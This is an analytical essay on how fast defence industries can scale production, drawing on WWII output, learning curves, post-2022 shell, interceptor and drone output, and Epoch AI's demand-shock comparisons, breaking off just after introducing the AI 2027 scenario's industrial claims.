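They applied this formula to 38 of the 87 major weapons programmes in the 2020 budget. The others lacked usable data, shared a production line, or were ships, which needed a separate calculation.

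| Years to replace the inventory | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, economical rate | 13.8 | 10.2 |
| 2020, surge | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| 2008, surge | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| 1999, surge | 6.6 | 4.3 |

Breaking Defense's *US war surge production too slow CSIS finds* (2021) treats the rise in mean replacement time from 6.6 to 8.4 years as a sign that industry has become more brittle because mergers removed spare capacity. This is plausible, but the figures can't confirm it, because replacement time also rises when the armed forces want a larger inventory, even if no factory loses capacity, and the mix of weapons changed between 1999 and 2020. A better test would compare maximum production rates for similar weapons over time.

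Across programmes of all sizes, missiles and munitions take an average of 6.9 years to replace, ground systems 5.7 and wheeled vehicles 3.3. Wheeled vehicles may be faster to replace because trucks have close civilian equivalents, but trucks are also simpler to make.

Ships take far longer to replace. At the Navy's surge rates, American yards could build about 15 ships a year, compared with about 9 in its plans for 2021 to 2025. Replacing 96 cruisers and destroyers at three a year would take 32 years, plus almost eight years from contract to delivery. The submarine figures appear to contain an error. Cancian and colleagues report that replacing 71 boats at three a year would take 11 years, or 20 with delivery time, but 71 divided by three is almost 24, which brings the total to about 32 years.

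These figures assume that the armed forces lose everything and that nobody builds a factory for years, so they are not forecasts. The assumptions become less realistic as the replacement time grows. For a short war, the figures may be too low, because the lead time comes from ordinary repeat orders, and Cancian and colleagues think that reaching the surge rate would probably take longer.

The method can also estimate how long it would take to recover from partial losses. In Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026), Cancian estimates that American forces used about half their inventory of four of the seven munitions he examined in the conflict with Iran. Replacing half an inventory takes more than half as long as replacing all of it, because the lead time stays the same. Based on the 2020 average for missiles, replacing half would take roughly four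 years. This estimate is rough because the average may not fit these four munitions and some production lines have expanded since 2022.

CSIS's later *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* classes Ukraine, Israel and Russia as wartime economies, partly because of their high military burdens. This classification does not update the replacement times.

### When factories count on the same supplier

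Capacity estimates for individual plants can all be right and still add up to an impossible total. Suppose three factories each make 100 missiles a month, and each reports that it could make 250 in an emergency. Every missile needs one rocket motor, and the only motor supplier could make at most 450 a month.

Adding the factories' answers gives an emergency capacity of 750 missiles a month, or 2.5 times current output. The supply of motors limits them to 450, or 1.5 times current output. In general, if each finished weapon needs a units of a shared part,

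feasible output = the smaller of (total capacity of the assembly plants) and (capacity of the supplier / a).

Under the Census instructions, each plant must assume that its suppliers can get everything they need, which builds this problem into the survey. The motor firm answers on the same basis, so its figure may depend on explosives that its own supplier can't deliver. The same problem arises with labour when several plants in one town plan to hire the same welders. Analysts could still use the survey to find bottlenecks if they matched each industry's emergency output with the parts and labour it needs, instead of just adding up the plants' answers.

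American defence production has many such bottlenecks. Cancian and colleagues cite an official finding that the sole domestic producer of some military explosives could not meet even peacetime demand. The F-35 fighter needs 300,000 different parts, of which Turkish firms made about a thousand. After Turkey was removed from the programme, replacing those parts took several years.

### What shipyard tonnage measures

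Shipbuilding comparisons often have a different flaw, which is that they combine commercial and naval capacity. A slide from the US Office of Naval Intelligence that became public in 2023 put Chinese shipbuilding capacity at about 23 million tons a year and American capacity at less than 100,000 tons, a ratio of more than 230 to 1. Most of the Chinese tonnage is commercial, while American yards build few large merchant ships and depend heavily on the Navy.

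Tonnage can misrepresent how much work a shipyard does, because some ships take more work per ton than others. If one yard completes a 100,000-ton bulk carrier and another completes two 10,000-ton destroyers, the first has five times the output by tonnage. But the second probably did more work, because a bulk carrier is largely an empty steel hull, while a destroyer is full of engines, sensors and weapons. Measuring aircraft output by weight has the same problem, since it can count one bomber as eleven fighters.

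The ratio is still useful for estimating capacity to build freighters and tankers and to repair ships, because commercial yards have docks, cranes and welders that a navy could use in a war. It is of little use for estimating how many destroyers China could build, because that depends on yards with the right skills and on the supply of radars, engines and missiles, which tonnage doesn't measure.

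### What the surveys of the 1930s achieved

The firms that American planners surveyed before the Second World War received over 90 per cent of wartime ordnance contracts, according to CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington. The Winchester Repeating Arms Company judged that its contacts with the government before the war had saved a year in expanding production of the M1 Garand rifle.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems because planners surveyed the largest and most capable firms, which would probably have won many of the contracts anyway. Winchester's estimate comes from the company itself, but it is more informative because it suggests how surveys could save time. A firm that has already studied the drawings and chosen its tools can start sooner, even if it misjudged its capacity.

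Wanek proposes something similar today, a reserve network of commercial manufacturers that would prepare in peacetime to make weapons, and expects it to cost less than building new plants. Cancian and colleagues see serious obstacles to converting civilian factories. Stealth coatings require specialized tools, the factories often lack the necessary cyber defences, and thousands of new workers would need security clearances at once.

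### Idle capacity and the American "miracle"

Much of America's spare capacity in 1940 was in idle factories and unemployed workers, which a survey of weapons plants alone would have missed. Gropman puts unemployment at 8.1 million that year and 0.7 million in 1944. Manufacturing employment rose from 10.2 million in 1939 to 16.6 million in 1944.

*u\* = √uv* (Michaillat and Saez, 2022) classifies a labour market as too slack when unemployed workers outnumber vacancies, and as too tight when vacancies outnumber unemployed workers. By this standard, World War II ended the slack of the Depression in the United States. During the Korean War, there were about 1.2 vacancies for every unemployed worker between 1951 and 1953, so there was much less slack to draw on.

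Gropman concludes that there was no American production "miracle", because munitions output grew from a depressed base. He compares the 25 per cent rise in industrial production between 1941 and 1945 with the 53 per cent rise during the peacetime boom between 1921 and 1925. If both periods end a year earlier, before wartime production fell, the increases are 45 per cent for the war and 38 per cent for the 1920s. In his view, the weapons came from converting civilian industry and from generous government spending on plant.

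The employment figures support his view that slack was important, but his comparison with the 1920s is a poor test of it. The peacetime boom also started from a depressed base, since 1921 was the bottom of a severe recession. By 1941, however, rearmament had already put many people back to work. The comparison does show that total industrial output did not grow at an unprecedented rate during the war.

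A depressed base also cannot explain most of the growth in munitions. Gropman writes that war took less than 2 per cent of national output in 1939 and 40 per cent in 1944, while industrial production roughly doubled. Suppose for illustration that all output doubled, from 100 to 200. War output would then rise 40-fold, from 2 to 80. If total output had stayed at 100, the same shift in shares would still have raised war output 20-fold, from 2 to 40.

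Slack made a much bigger difference to civilians. In this example, non-war output rises from 98 to 120 if the economy doubles, but falls to 60 if it does not grow. The calculation overstates the growth of the whole economy, since industry grew faster than most other sectors. It also treats the shift as independent of the slack, though Congress and voters might never have accepted such a large shift without idle workers.

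The small size of the arms industry in 1939 is separate from the depressed state of the economy. American factories made 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943. This 95-fold rise was so large mainly because the country had made almost no tanks before. An economy at full employment with a tiny arms industry could also multiply its arms output many times over in a year, so a forecast that uses a growth rate from 1940 should adjust for both the slack in the economy and the initial size of the arms industry.

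### How new plant raises the ceiling

An estimate based on existing plant can be far too low over several years. The American aircraft industry made 5,865 aircraft in 1939 and 96,379 in 1944. Even if every factory had worked only a single shift in 1939, running them all around the clock would have raised that year's output to at most about 25,000 without faster work or new plant.

Gropman reports that the aircraft industry's floor space grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943, or about 13-fold. The number of aircraft produced grew 16-fold, so annual output per square foot rose by only about 28 per cent. The value of output per square foot rose almost fivefold, because the average aircraft was worth $176,000 in 1944, compared with $48,000 in 1939. Much of that increase reflects heavier and more powerful aircraft, so a count of aircraft understates how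 much more the factories were producing. By either measure, the industry could not have expanded this much in its old buildings.

New factories take time to affect output. Spending on factory construction was about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. This spending began to fall after the third quarter of 1942, over a year before munitions output peaked.

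Construction also competes with production. Gropman notes that building plants used scarce materials, machinery and workers at the expense of current output. A government that wants the most weapons after six months should therefore build fewer plants than one that wants the most after three years. Output early in a mobilization may be low because the government is investing for a long war, rather than because industry is slow to respond.

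### Learning curves

Output from existing plant can also rise because workers and managers get better at making a product. A learning curve describes how its unit cost falls as cumulative output grows. The usual formula, given in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024), is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b),

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth and b measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For a 20 per cent fall per doubling, 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b = −ln 0.8 / ln 2, or about 0.32.

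| Cumulative output | Doublings | Cost of that unit, first unit = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 80 |
| 4 | 2 | 64 |
| 16 | 4 | 41 |
| 128 | 7 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 11 |

The formula often uses labour hours instead of money. At this rate, the fall in the hours needed to build a Ju 88 bomber, from 100,000 in 1939 to 15,300 in 1941, would require cumulative output to double more than eight times, or rise about 340-fold.

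Because unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, learning helps new products much more than old ones. A factory that has made 100 missiles needs to make only 100 more to cut unit cost by another 20 per cent. If it has made 10,000, it needs to make another 10,000, which takes five years at 2,000 a year.

Learning by itself also produces slowing growth. Suppose a factory keeps the same number of workers, has enough machines and materials, and follows the curve from its first unit. Each unit takes hours proportional to n^(−b), so the rate of production is proportional to n^b. Solving for output over time gives

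production rate ∝ t^(b / (1 − b)),

where t is the time since production began. With b at 0.32, the exponent is about 0.47. The rate of production almost doubles between the third and twelfth months, but needs until the fourth year to almost double again. Steady exponential growth therefore needs more workers and plant as well as learning.

#### How much of the wartime saving came from learning?

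It is hard to tell whether higher output causes lower costs. If cumulative output n grows at a constant rate g, then n = e^(g × t) and unit cost falls in proportion to e^(−b × g × t). A general improvement in technology at the rate b × g would produce the same path of costs. In peacetime, lower costs can also cause higher output, because customers buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper.

The Liberty ship was long a standard example of learning, because yards built the same basic design repeatedly in fewer and fewer hours. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), the economist Peter Thompson used the yards' records to show that they had kept investing in equipment during the programme. Earlier studies had treated the yards' capital as fixed, so they attributed hours saved by better equipment to learning. Thompson also found that some of the apparent gain reflected lower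 quality, because faster work led to more hull fractures. Learning was still important, but its effect was considerably smaller than earlier studies had estimated.

In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and J. Doyne Farmer examined whether increasing production causes costs to fall. They studied American military production in the Second World War because orders depended on the needs of the war, not on whether a weapon had become cheaper. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to production experience and to a trend that would have occurred anyway.

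If that split applied to a measured fall of 20 per cent per doubling, experience would account for a fall of about 11 per cent (a factor of √0.8). A planner who used the full 20 per cent to predict the effect of larger orders would expect almost twice that saving.

Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024) suggests that pressure on capacity can raise productivity. He studied American aircraft plants during World War II and used changes in military strategy to identify changes in demand unrelated to a plant's efficiency. Productivity rose more in plants closer to their capacity limits. These plants improved their production methods, contracted out more work and reduced absenteeism. A survey taken before a war would miss such gains, because managers would not yet have had to look for them. But contracting out helps only if suppliers have spare capacity.

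Alexander Field reaches a much less favourable conclusion about manufacturing as a whole. In *The Decline of US Manufacturing Productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he finds that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell over the period. He blames the sudden switch to products firms had little experience of making, and shortages that left workers and machines idle. Gropman also considers American wartime productivity growth unimpressive by international standards.

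These results can be consistent. Suppose a car factory produces $100 of output per hour of work, falls to $50 when it switches to bombers, and reaches $90 by the end of the war. Its productivity in making bombers has risen by 80 per cent, but it is still less productive than when it made cars. Thompson and Ilzetzki measured improvement within shipyards and aircraft plants, while Field's totals also include the losses from changing products.

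Field's result depends on how he values munitions relative to civilian goods, which is difficult when the government is almost the only buyer. But the initial loss matters for any claim about rapid conversion. If the factory in the example improved steadily from $50 to $90 an hour over two years, it would average $70. Assuming $90 from the first day would overstate its output over those two years by almost 30 per cent, even before counting the weeks when it produced nothing while workers changed the tools.

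## Comparing mobilizations across eras

American factories made 95 times as many tanks in 1943 as in 1940. Between 2023 and 2025, Lockheed Martin raised deliveries of its Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor by about 60 per cent. American industry may well have become slower, but these two figures aren't enough to show it. Tank production started from almost nothing, car factories had switched to military work, and people remember the case because it succeeded, all of which exaggerate the contrast.

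At least six things can spoil a comparison of this kind, and each has a rough check.

| Source of error | Check |
|---|---|
| Weapons differ in complexity and quality | Compare similar products, or weight output by cost or labour hours |
| Small outputs multiply easily | Start both counts at the same share of the later peak or target |
| Some civilian plant converts more easily than the rest | Find out what the plant made before, and date the first item that passed inspection |
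| Supply chains differ in depth | Find the output of every stage and take the smallest |
| Governments differ in legal powers and urgency | Compare orders with capacity, and note what the government could compel firms to do |
| Authors choose successful cases | Follow every product on a list written before anyone knew the results |

Starting levels can't explain why American artillery shell output grew so much more slowly after February 2022 than total American munitions output did in the Second World War. Shell output in February 2022 was 14 per cent of the target that the Army later set, and munitions output in September 1941 was 15 per cent of its December 1943 level. Munitions output took about six months to reach 36 per cent, while shell output took 49 months. The comparison is imperfect because by September 1941 the government had been paying for new plants for over a year, and because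 munitions output is measured against a peak that the country reached, while shell output is measured against a target that it missed.

The tendency to choose successful cases is harder to correct, because failed programmes attract less attention. Peck (2026) reports in *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* that the contractor had delivered 1.5 per cent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026. Ruhe and Cicurel (2026) report in *Arsenal of Procrastination* that the United States has received no THAAD missile-defence interceptors since 2023. Few authors would pick either programme to show how fast industry can move. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* lists the eight munitions for which Congress approved multiyear purchases in its 2026 budget, which could serve as a sample. Anyone who followed all eight would have to include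 disappointing programmes, because the list contains THAAD as well as the Patriot interceptor.

### Deliveries and targets since 2022

Production since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine can be used to test these checks. The table lists announced targets separately from what factories delivered, and its doubling times are based only on deliveries.

| Product | Start | Starting rate | Announced target | Latest achieved rate | Doubling time |
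|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 155 mm shells | February 2022 | 14,000 a month | 100,000 a month by October 2025 | 36,000 a month, March 2026 | 36 months |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | 2023 | About 385 a year | 2,000 a year by 2030 | 620 in 2025 | 35 months |
| Small attack drones for the war in Ukraine | 2022 | Workshop scale, no firm count | No single target | Over 2 million a year | Roughly 4 to 18 months, depending on the assumed start |

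Output of shells and interceptors doubled at nearly the same pace, even though the two have almost nothing in common. A product's complexity alone is therefore a poor predictor of how fast its output grows.

#### American shells

The average of 36 months combines a rise with a standstill. Output had passed 28,000 shells a month in 2023, according to Shephard's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. By July 2025 it was 40,000, but the Army had announced the same rate nearly a year earlier (Minadeo 2025, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*). Output therefore doubled about every 20 months until the late summer of 2024 and then stopped growing. The Pentagon's inspector general put it at 36,000 in March 2026, and the Army confirmed in July that this was still the rate, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*.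 The apparent fall from 40,000 may only reflect a different counting method.

Announced targets were much more optimistic throughout. The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed* reports that in early 2024 the Army planned for 60,000 shells a month by that October, 75,000 by April 2025 and 100,000 by October 2025. Meeting the last target would have required output to double every 15 or 16 months from the invasion. As late as June 2025, Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reported that the Army would probably miss the October 2025 target by only a few months.

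Problems in the supply chain caused the miss. A lack of money doesn't appear to explain it, since the Army spent $4.5 billion on producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026). The U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production* describes how steel travels from Ohio to two plants in Pennsylvania, which turn it into shell bodies, and then to Iowa, where workers fill the shells with explosive. Most propellant and charges come from plants in Virginia and Tennessee. A usable round also needs a fuze and a primer.

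Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for each plant that makes the metal bodies.

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Bodies a month, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
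| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The inspector general called metal bodies the limiting factor for reaching 100,000 rounds, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). That seems right for the target, but a shortage of bodies doesn't fully explain current output. If the plants were making 46,000 bodies a month and the Army was finishing 36,000 rounds, then 10,000 bodies a month were being stockpiled, awaiting completion or going unfinished for some other reason. The two figures may also measure different things, such as what a plant can make and what the Army accepted.

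The same check casts doubt on the latest forecast. The Army expects to be able to load, assemble and pack 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027, and Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, concludes from this that the Army will comfortably exceed its goal of 100,000. But output also depends on the supply of shell bodies. The three working plants could make 71,000 bodies a month if they all met their goals, and the Army's revised plan adds 20,000 from Mesquite, for a total of 91,000. The Army expects another 9,000 a month from other suppliers, but only by December 2028. On these plans, and without a stock of spare bodies, production would reach 100,000 rounds a month more than three years late.

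#### What the Mesquite plant shows about conversion

The Mesquite plant shows that machinery for one product can be hard to convert to another that looks similar. The Army issued the contract in November 2022, and the plant opened in May 2024 after an investment of $469 million. To save time, the contractor, a unit of General Dynamics, adapted machinery that made bodies for an older 155 mm shell, the M107, to make the newer M795, which is slightly heavier and longer. By March 2026, 40 months after the contract, the plant had not made one body that met the specifications. Measuring the lag only to the plant's opening would have given 18 months.

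An apparent counterexample from civilian industry involves only one missile component. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Gets GM Defense-Made PAC-3 MSE Components* reports that GM Defense, part of the car maker General Motors, signed a contract on 6 August 2026 to make housings for the Patriot interceptor and delivered the first batch on 28 August. Twenty-two days is fast, but GM already knew how to cast and machine metal, and GM and Lockheed Martin had probably done a good deal of work before signing. The case supports a claim about making certain parts in civilian plants, not a claim that a car factory can start making missiles in three weeks.

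New machinery also takes time to obtain and bring into production, even when it suits the job. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the equipment for shell plants has long lead times. A year after its ribbon-cutting, the Ingersoll plant was still working up to mass production because of the testing the process requires.

#### European shells

Europe seems to have increased its shell output faster than the United States. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that combined American and European output went from roughly no growth to growing 1.7-fold a year, or doubling about every 16 months. American output grew only about 1.5-fold a year even during the good period to the late summer of 2024. If the combined figure covers the same period, European output must have grown more than 1.7-fold a year.

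How much more depends on the starting shares. If Europe and the United States made equal numbers of shells in early 2022, a combined multiplier of 1.7 over two and a half years would require European output to grow almost fivefold, or double about every 13 months. This estimate is inferred from a rounded figure and would change if the period were different. Confirming it would require a count of delivered shells, since a factory's stated capacity can be far above its output, as the American plants show.

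### Patriot interceptors

The Patriot figures come from the manufacturer, but they are deliveries, not forecasts. Lockheed Martin (2025) reported delivering more than 500 interceptors in 2024, over 30 per cent more than in 2023. European Security & Defence (2026) gives 620 for 2025, an increase of more than 60 per cent in two years.

Lockheed Martin started investing more than a year before the Army awarded a contract, in October 2024, to raise capacity to 650 interceptors a year. The plant extension that opened in 2022 also preceded the decision that might seem to have caused it.

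The target has since risen. Shephard's *Lockheed’s deal to triple PAC-3 MSE production opens doors to portfolio boost* mentions a projected 750 interceptors a year by 2027 and reports an agreement that aims to raise annual capacity to 2,000. To deliver 2,000 in 2030, Lockheed Martin would have to double output about every 35 months, the same pace as between 2023 and 2025, so the target is less ambitious than "tripling production" sounds. Keeping up that pace will still get harder in absolute terms, because annual output rose by about 235 interceptors in those two years and would have to rise by 1,380 in the next five.

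Orders can suggest a much faster mobilization than deliveries do. American requests for the interceptor rose from 341 in the 2026 budget to 3,203 in the 2027 budget, a ninefold increase. According to CSIS, 92 per cent of the larger number depended on a spending bill that might not pass, and interceptors of this class take 25 to 51 months to manufacture. A chart of requests would show a mobilization in a single year, but the interceptors might not arrive until the end of the decade.

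#### Were orders holding production back?

Low American orders did not leave the Patriot interceptor factory idle, although firmer long-term orders might have persuaded the company to expand it sooner. Ruhe and Cicurel blame slow output partly on Congress, because the Pentagon bought 341 interceptors in 2026 when the production line's normal rate was 650. If they are right, the growth rate reflects political urgency more than industrial capacity. But foreign governments were buying from the same line, which delivered 620 interceptors in 2025, close to its normal rate. Ruhe and Cicurel also report that $4.5 billion of a $4.76 billion contract in April 2026 covered interceptors already owed to foreign partners.

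Their argument works better for the Tomahawk cruise missile, for which they count about 64 orders against a normal rate of 250. More generally, the United States has bought most of its munitions since 2022 through peacetime procedures, without ordering car makers to stop making cars. *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) quotes the Government Accountability Office's finding that the Pentagon has no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements. A slow rise in production under these conditions gives a minimum for what American industry could do with wartime powers, but doesn't show how much more it could do.

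Ruhe and Cicurel also list 2,000 interceptors a year as the fastest pace possible at existing plants. The 2030 target is the same number but depends on building more plant capacity, so 2,000 is probably the wrong figure for a surge.

#### When the product changes

Interceptor counts will soon be harder to compare because Lockheed Martin is developing a cheaper version of the PAC-3 MSE, the ACE, for use against simpler threats. The ACE has a simpler motor and a warhead that explodes near its target, whereas the MSE destroys a missile by hitting it. Sprenger (2026), in *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*, puts the ACE's cost at half that of the MSE.

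If a company makes 1,000 MSEs one year, and 1,000 MSEs and 1,000 ACEs the next, the number of interceptors doubles, but output weighted by cost rises by only 50 per cent. The count may be the better measure of usefulness if the enemy mainly sends cheap drones, but it would be misleading for comparing industrial effort across eras.

### Why drones rose faster than shells

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, often straight into a target. Denain and Rivière report that production began in artisan workshops, without traditional factories, and that the war in Ukraine raised it to more than 2 million a year. Neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes a verified count for the whole war, and officials' statements can mix drones made, drones bought and drones that factories could make with more funding. The evidence is therefore too imprecise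 to support a doubling time for either country.

Still, the workshops help explain why drone output could rise faster than shell output. Shell bodies need a heavy forging line that has few other uses, and adding a line means ordering machines and waiting for them. Drone makers can expand by adding tables and people. Most of the parts they assemble resemble ones that civilian industry makes in huge numbers. Denain and Rivière put world output of cameras at 7 billion a year and of batteries at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even millions of drones use a small share.

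Drone makers could draw on a supply chain that consumer electronics firms had already built. The chain has many stages, but the upstream ones had spare output when the war began. For shells, several stages had to expand together. The drone makers' advantage has limits, because an attack drone also needs an explosive charge, and Denain and Rivière expect propellers and possibly chips to become constraints at much higher volumes.

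Complexity here includes what buyers demand of a product as well as how many parts it has. An army at war can accept a drone that often fails if it is cheap and arrives this month. The inspectors at Mesquite were checking shell bodies against a fixed specification, and a faulty shell can kill the crew that fires it.

American plans for cheap weapons assume that some of this speed will carry over. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, launched in December 2025, is supposed to field about 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027. The first 1,000 Barracuda-500M low-cost cruise missiles are due in 2027 under an agreement signed in May 2026. CSIS contrasts this with the 34 months between contract and first delivery listed in budget documents for the Tomahawk. However, that compares an established missile with a promise about a new one, and the early schedule for 155 mm shells also looked good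 before it slipped.

### What Russia's metal-goods index measures

Russia keeps its output of shells and missiles secret, so its starting rates, targets and delivered rates for munitions can't be compared directly with the American figures. Many analysts use the official monthly index for fabricated metal products, a category that includes weapons and ammunition but also metal structures for buildings, boilers, tanks for storing liquids, hand tools and cutlery.

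The index is useful for timing changes in arms production. If output of metal goods jumps soon after the invasion while construction is flat, arms production is a likely reason. A long plateau later would suggest that the factories had reached a limit or that orders had levelled off. The index can also rule out exaggerated claims. If arms made up 30 per cent of the category before the war, a tenfold rise in arms output would push the index from 100 to 370 even if nothing else grew, so an index far below that would contradict a claim of tenfold growth.

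An index that combines munitions with civilian metal goods can't give a multiplier for munitions unless we know their share. Suppose the index has risen from 100 to 160 and civilian output has not grown. Munitions output has then tripled if it started at 30 per cent of the total, or doubled if it started at 60 per cent. If civilian output instead grew by a fifth, the first estimate falls to about 2.5 times.

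Much of the war economy lies outside the category. The standard classification counts tanks and aircraft as transport equipment and explosives as chemicals, so most drone production probably falls under other categories. Price changes and repairs can distort this index, as they can any other, and outsiders can't correct for prices that the state keeps secret.

Spending offers only a loose cross-check, because it includes soldiers' pay and payments to families as well as arms. Cooper's growth estimates for Russian military spending imply a doubling time of about 26 months at the 2024 pace and almost 12 years at the 2025 pace. Neither figure is a doubling time for shells, but they make it unlikely that total Russian arms purchases kept doubling every few months through 2025.

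### Epoch AI's comparison of demand shocks

Denain and Rivière compare growth before and after six sudden increases in demand to learn how quickly robot production might rise if robots suddenly became much more useful. The first two columns below show their annual multipliers, and the other three are calculated from them.

| Case | Before | After | Doubling time after, months | Ratio of multipliers | Ratio of logarithmic growth rates |
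|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 | About 4.7 | Undefined |
| FPV drones, world | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| American and European shells | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 | About 1.7 | Undefined |

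The paper concludes that demand shocks accelerated growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times "in the most comparable cases". That range leaves out two of the six rows, the highest (rubber, at 4.7) and the lowest (drones, at 1.2). Leaving out rubber is defensible, since the industry barely existed beforehand. Leaving out drones is odder, because the paper's summary names drone production in Ukraine as an example of the range.

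The drone row also looks wrong for what its label describes. Taken literally, it would mean that drone production grew more slowly than shell production. At an annual multiplier of 1.32, output grows 2.3-fold in three years, so the world would have needed to start at about 870,000 drones a year to reach 2 million. That is hard to reconcile with artisan workshops. The row may well describe a much broader market in which attack drones are a small part. Elsewhere in the same report, Denain and Rivière estimate that production of drones of all kinds, about 16 million in 2025, doubles every 33 months, which is a similar multiplier of 1.29.

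They also write that the accelerated rates can last for years as long as demand is real. The wartime evidence is mixed. American tank output rose 95-fold between 1940 and 1943, an average of 4.6-fold a year, which is close to their multiplier. But tank output then fell by almost half in 1944, and growth in combat aircraft output slowed. Weakening demand explains some of this, but not why American shell output stopped growing after two and a half years, while the Army was still trying to almost triple it.

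### Two definitions of acceleration

The last two columns of the table answer the same question, how much the shock accelerated growth, and they disagree. If a is the annual multiplier before the shock and b the multiplier after it, the two measures are

R = b / a and K = ln b / ln a.

For American fighters, R is 2.8 / 1.25 = 2.2, while K is 1.03 / 0.223 = 4.6. The two differ because R compares how many times larger output is after one year with and without the shock, while K compares the growth rates. K therefore also equals the ratio of the doubling times, which fell from about 37 months to 8.

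The choice between R and K changes the ranking as well as the size of the effect. Among the four cases that have both measures, American tanks rank second by R and last by K, while drones move from last to second. Tank production was already growing quickly before the shock, so there was less room for its growth rate to multiply.

R depends on the length of the period. For fighters, it is 2.24 over one year, 5.0 (2.24 squared) over two years, and only 1.07 over one month. K is 4.6 whatever the period. Anyone who reports R must therefore label it as an annual figure and apply it only to annual multipliers.

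The difference becomes serious when someone applies the acceleration to a new product. If the product's multiplier before the shock is m, the two predictions are m × R and m^K. The fighter values give these annual multipliers.

| Growth of the new product before the shock | Prediction from R | Prediction from K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (shrinking by 5 per cent a year) | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 1.05 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
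| 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.3 | 5.2 | 47 |

R and K agree only when the new product was growing exactly as fast as fighters were. For a slow-growing product, R predicts a doubling about every 10 months and K about every 37. For a product that was already growing quickly, K predicts a 47-fold rise in a year, a rate no factory is likely to sustain for long. For a shrinking product, K predicts that a surge in demand would speed up the decline.

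The two formulas make different assumptions about what a shock does. Multiplying by R adds a fixed amount to the logarithmic growth rate, as if new orders and new money added the same growth regardless of the earlier rate. Raising to the power K assumes that the shock speeds up the process already under way. That might suit a product whose makers were already expanding as fast as they could, if the shock shortened each round of expansion. It poorly describes a mature product, whose slow growth mostly reflects customer demand.

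R is also less sensitive than K to errors in the earlier growth rate. If American fighter output had been growing by 15 per cent a year before the shock instead of 25 per cent, R would rise from 2.2 to 2.4, but K would rise from 4.6 to 7.4. Pre-war growth is often the least reliable number in the comparison, because output was small and depended on a few orders.

R is therefore the better choice for an established product, and the projections by Denain and Rivière appear to use it. But no theory supports it, and six cases are too few to show that it is constant across industries. It would be safer to also check R's predictions against the growth rates reached after the shock in cases with similar plant and suppliers. If R implies that output of a complex product will double every 8 months, when output of the closest comparable products took 35 months to double, the prediction needs a specific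 reason why this case is different.

#### Starting from almost nothing

Neither measure works when output starts near zero. K divides by the logarithm of the baseline multiplier, which is zero when that multiplier is 1, so K is undefined for rubber and shells. A baseline multiplier of 1.01 or 1.02 would produce huge values that mean very little. R can still be calculated, but the multiplier in its numerator depends mostly on how small the first output was.

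For attack drones, the doubling time depends heavily on the starting level. If production reached 2 million a year after three years, it doubled about every 4 months from a start of 5,000 a year, every 7 months from 50,000, or every 18 months from 500,000. The final output is the same in each case, as is the number of factories and workers needed to sustain it. Denain and Rivière give a similar warning about humanoid robots, whose rapid recent growth comes from a tiny base.

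Synthetic rubber is the most useful of their cases here because it shows that a high multiplier can accompany a long build-up. Output grew 4.65-fold a year, the fastest rate in the table, yet they note that building the industry from near zero took four years, even with massive government funding and wartime urgency. For a new product, the time to reach a stated volume is the better measure, with separate dates for the first accepted unit and for volume production. No multiplier can describe the Mesquite plant's planned growth from nothing to 30,000 shell bodies a month. The contract dates from November 2022, and by March 2026 the plant had yet to make its first acceptable shell body.

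## Putting the scenarios' claims into measurable form

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI systems automate AI research and then become superintelligent, meaning better than the best humans in every field. They wanted it to be concrete enough for people to judge years later who had been right. Its industrial claims are hard to judge as written because most of them lack a start date, a threshold or a unit. Each missing detail could reasonably be filled in several ways, and the claimed speed can vary tenfold depending on the choice.

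### What the race ending depicts

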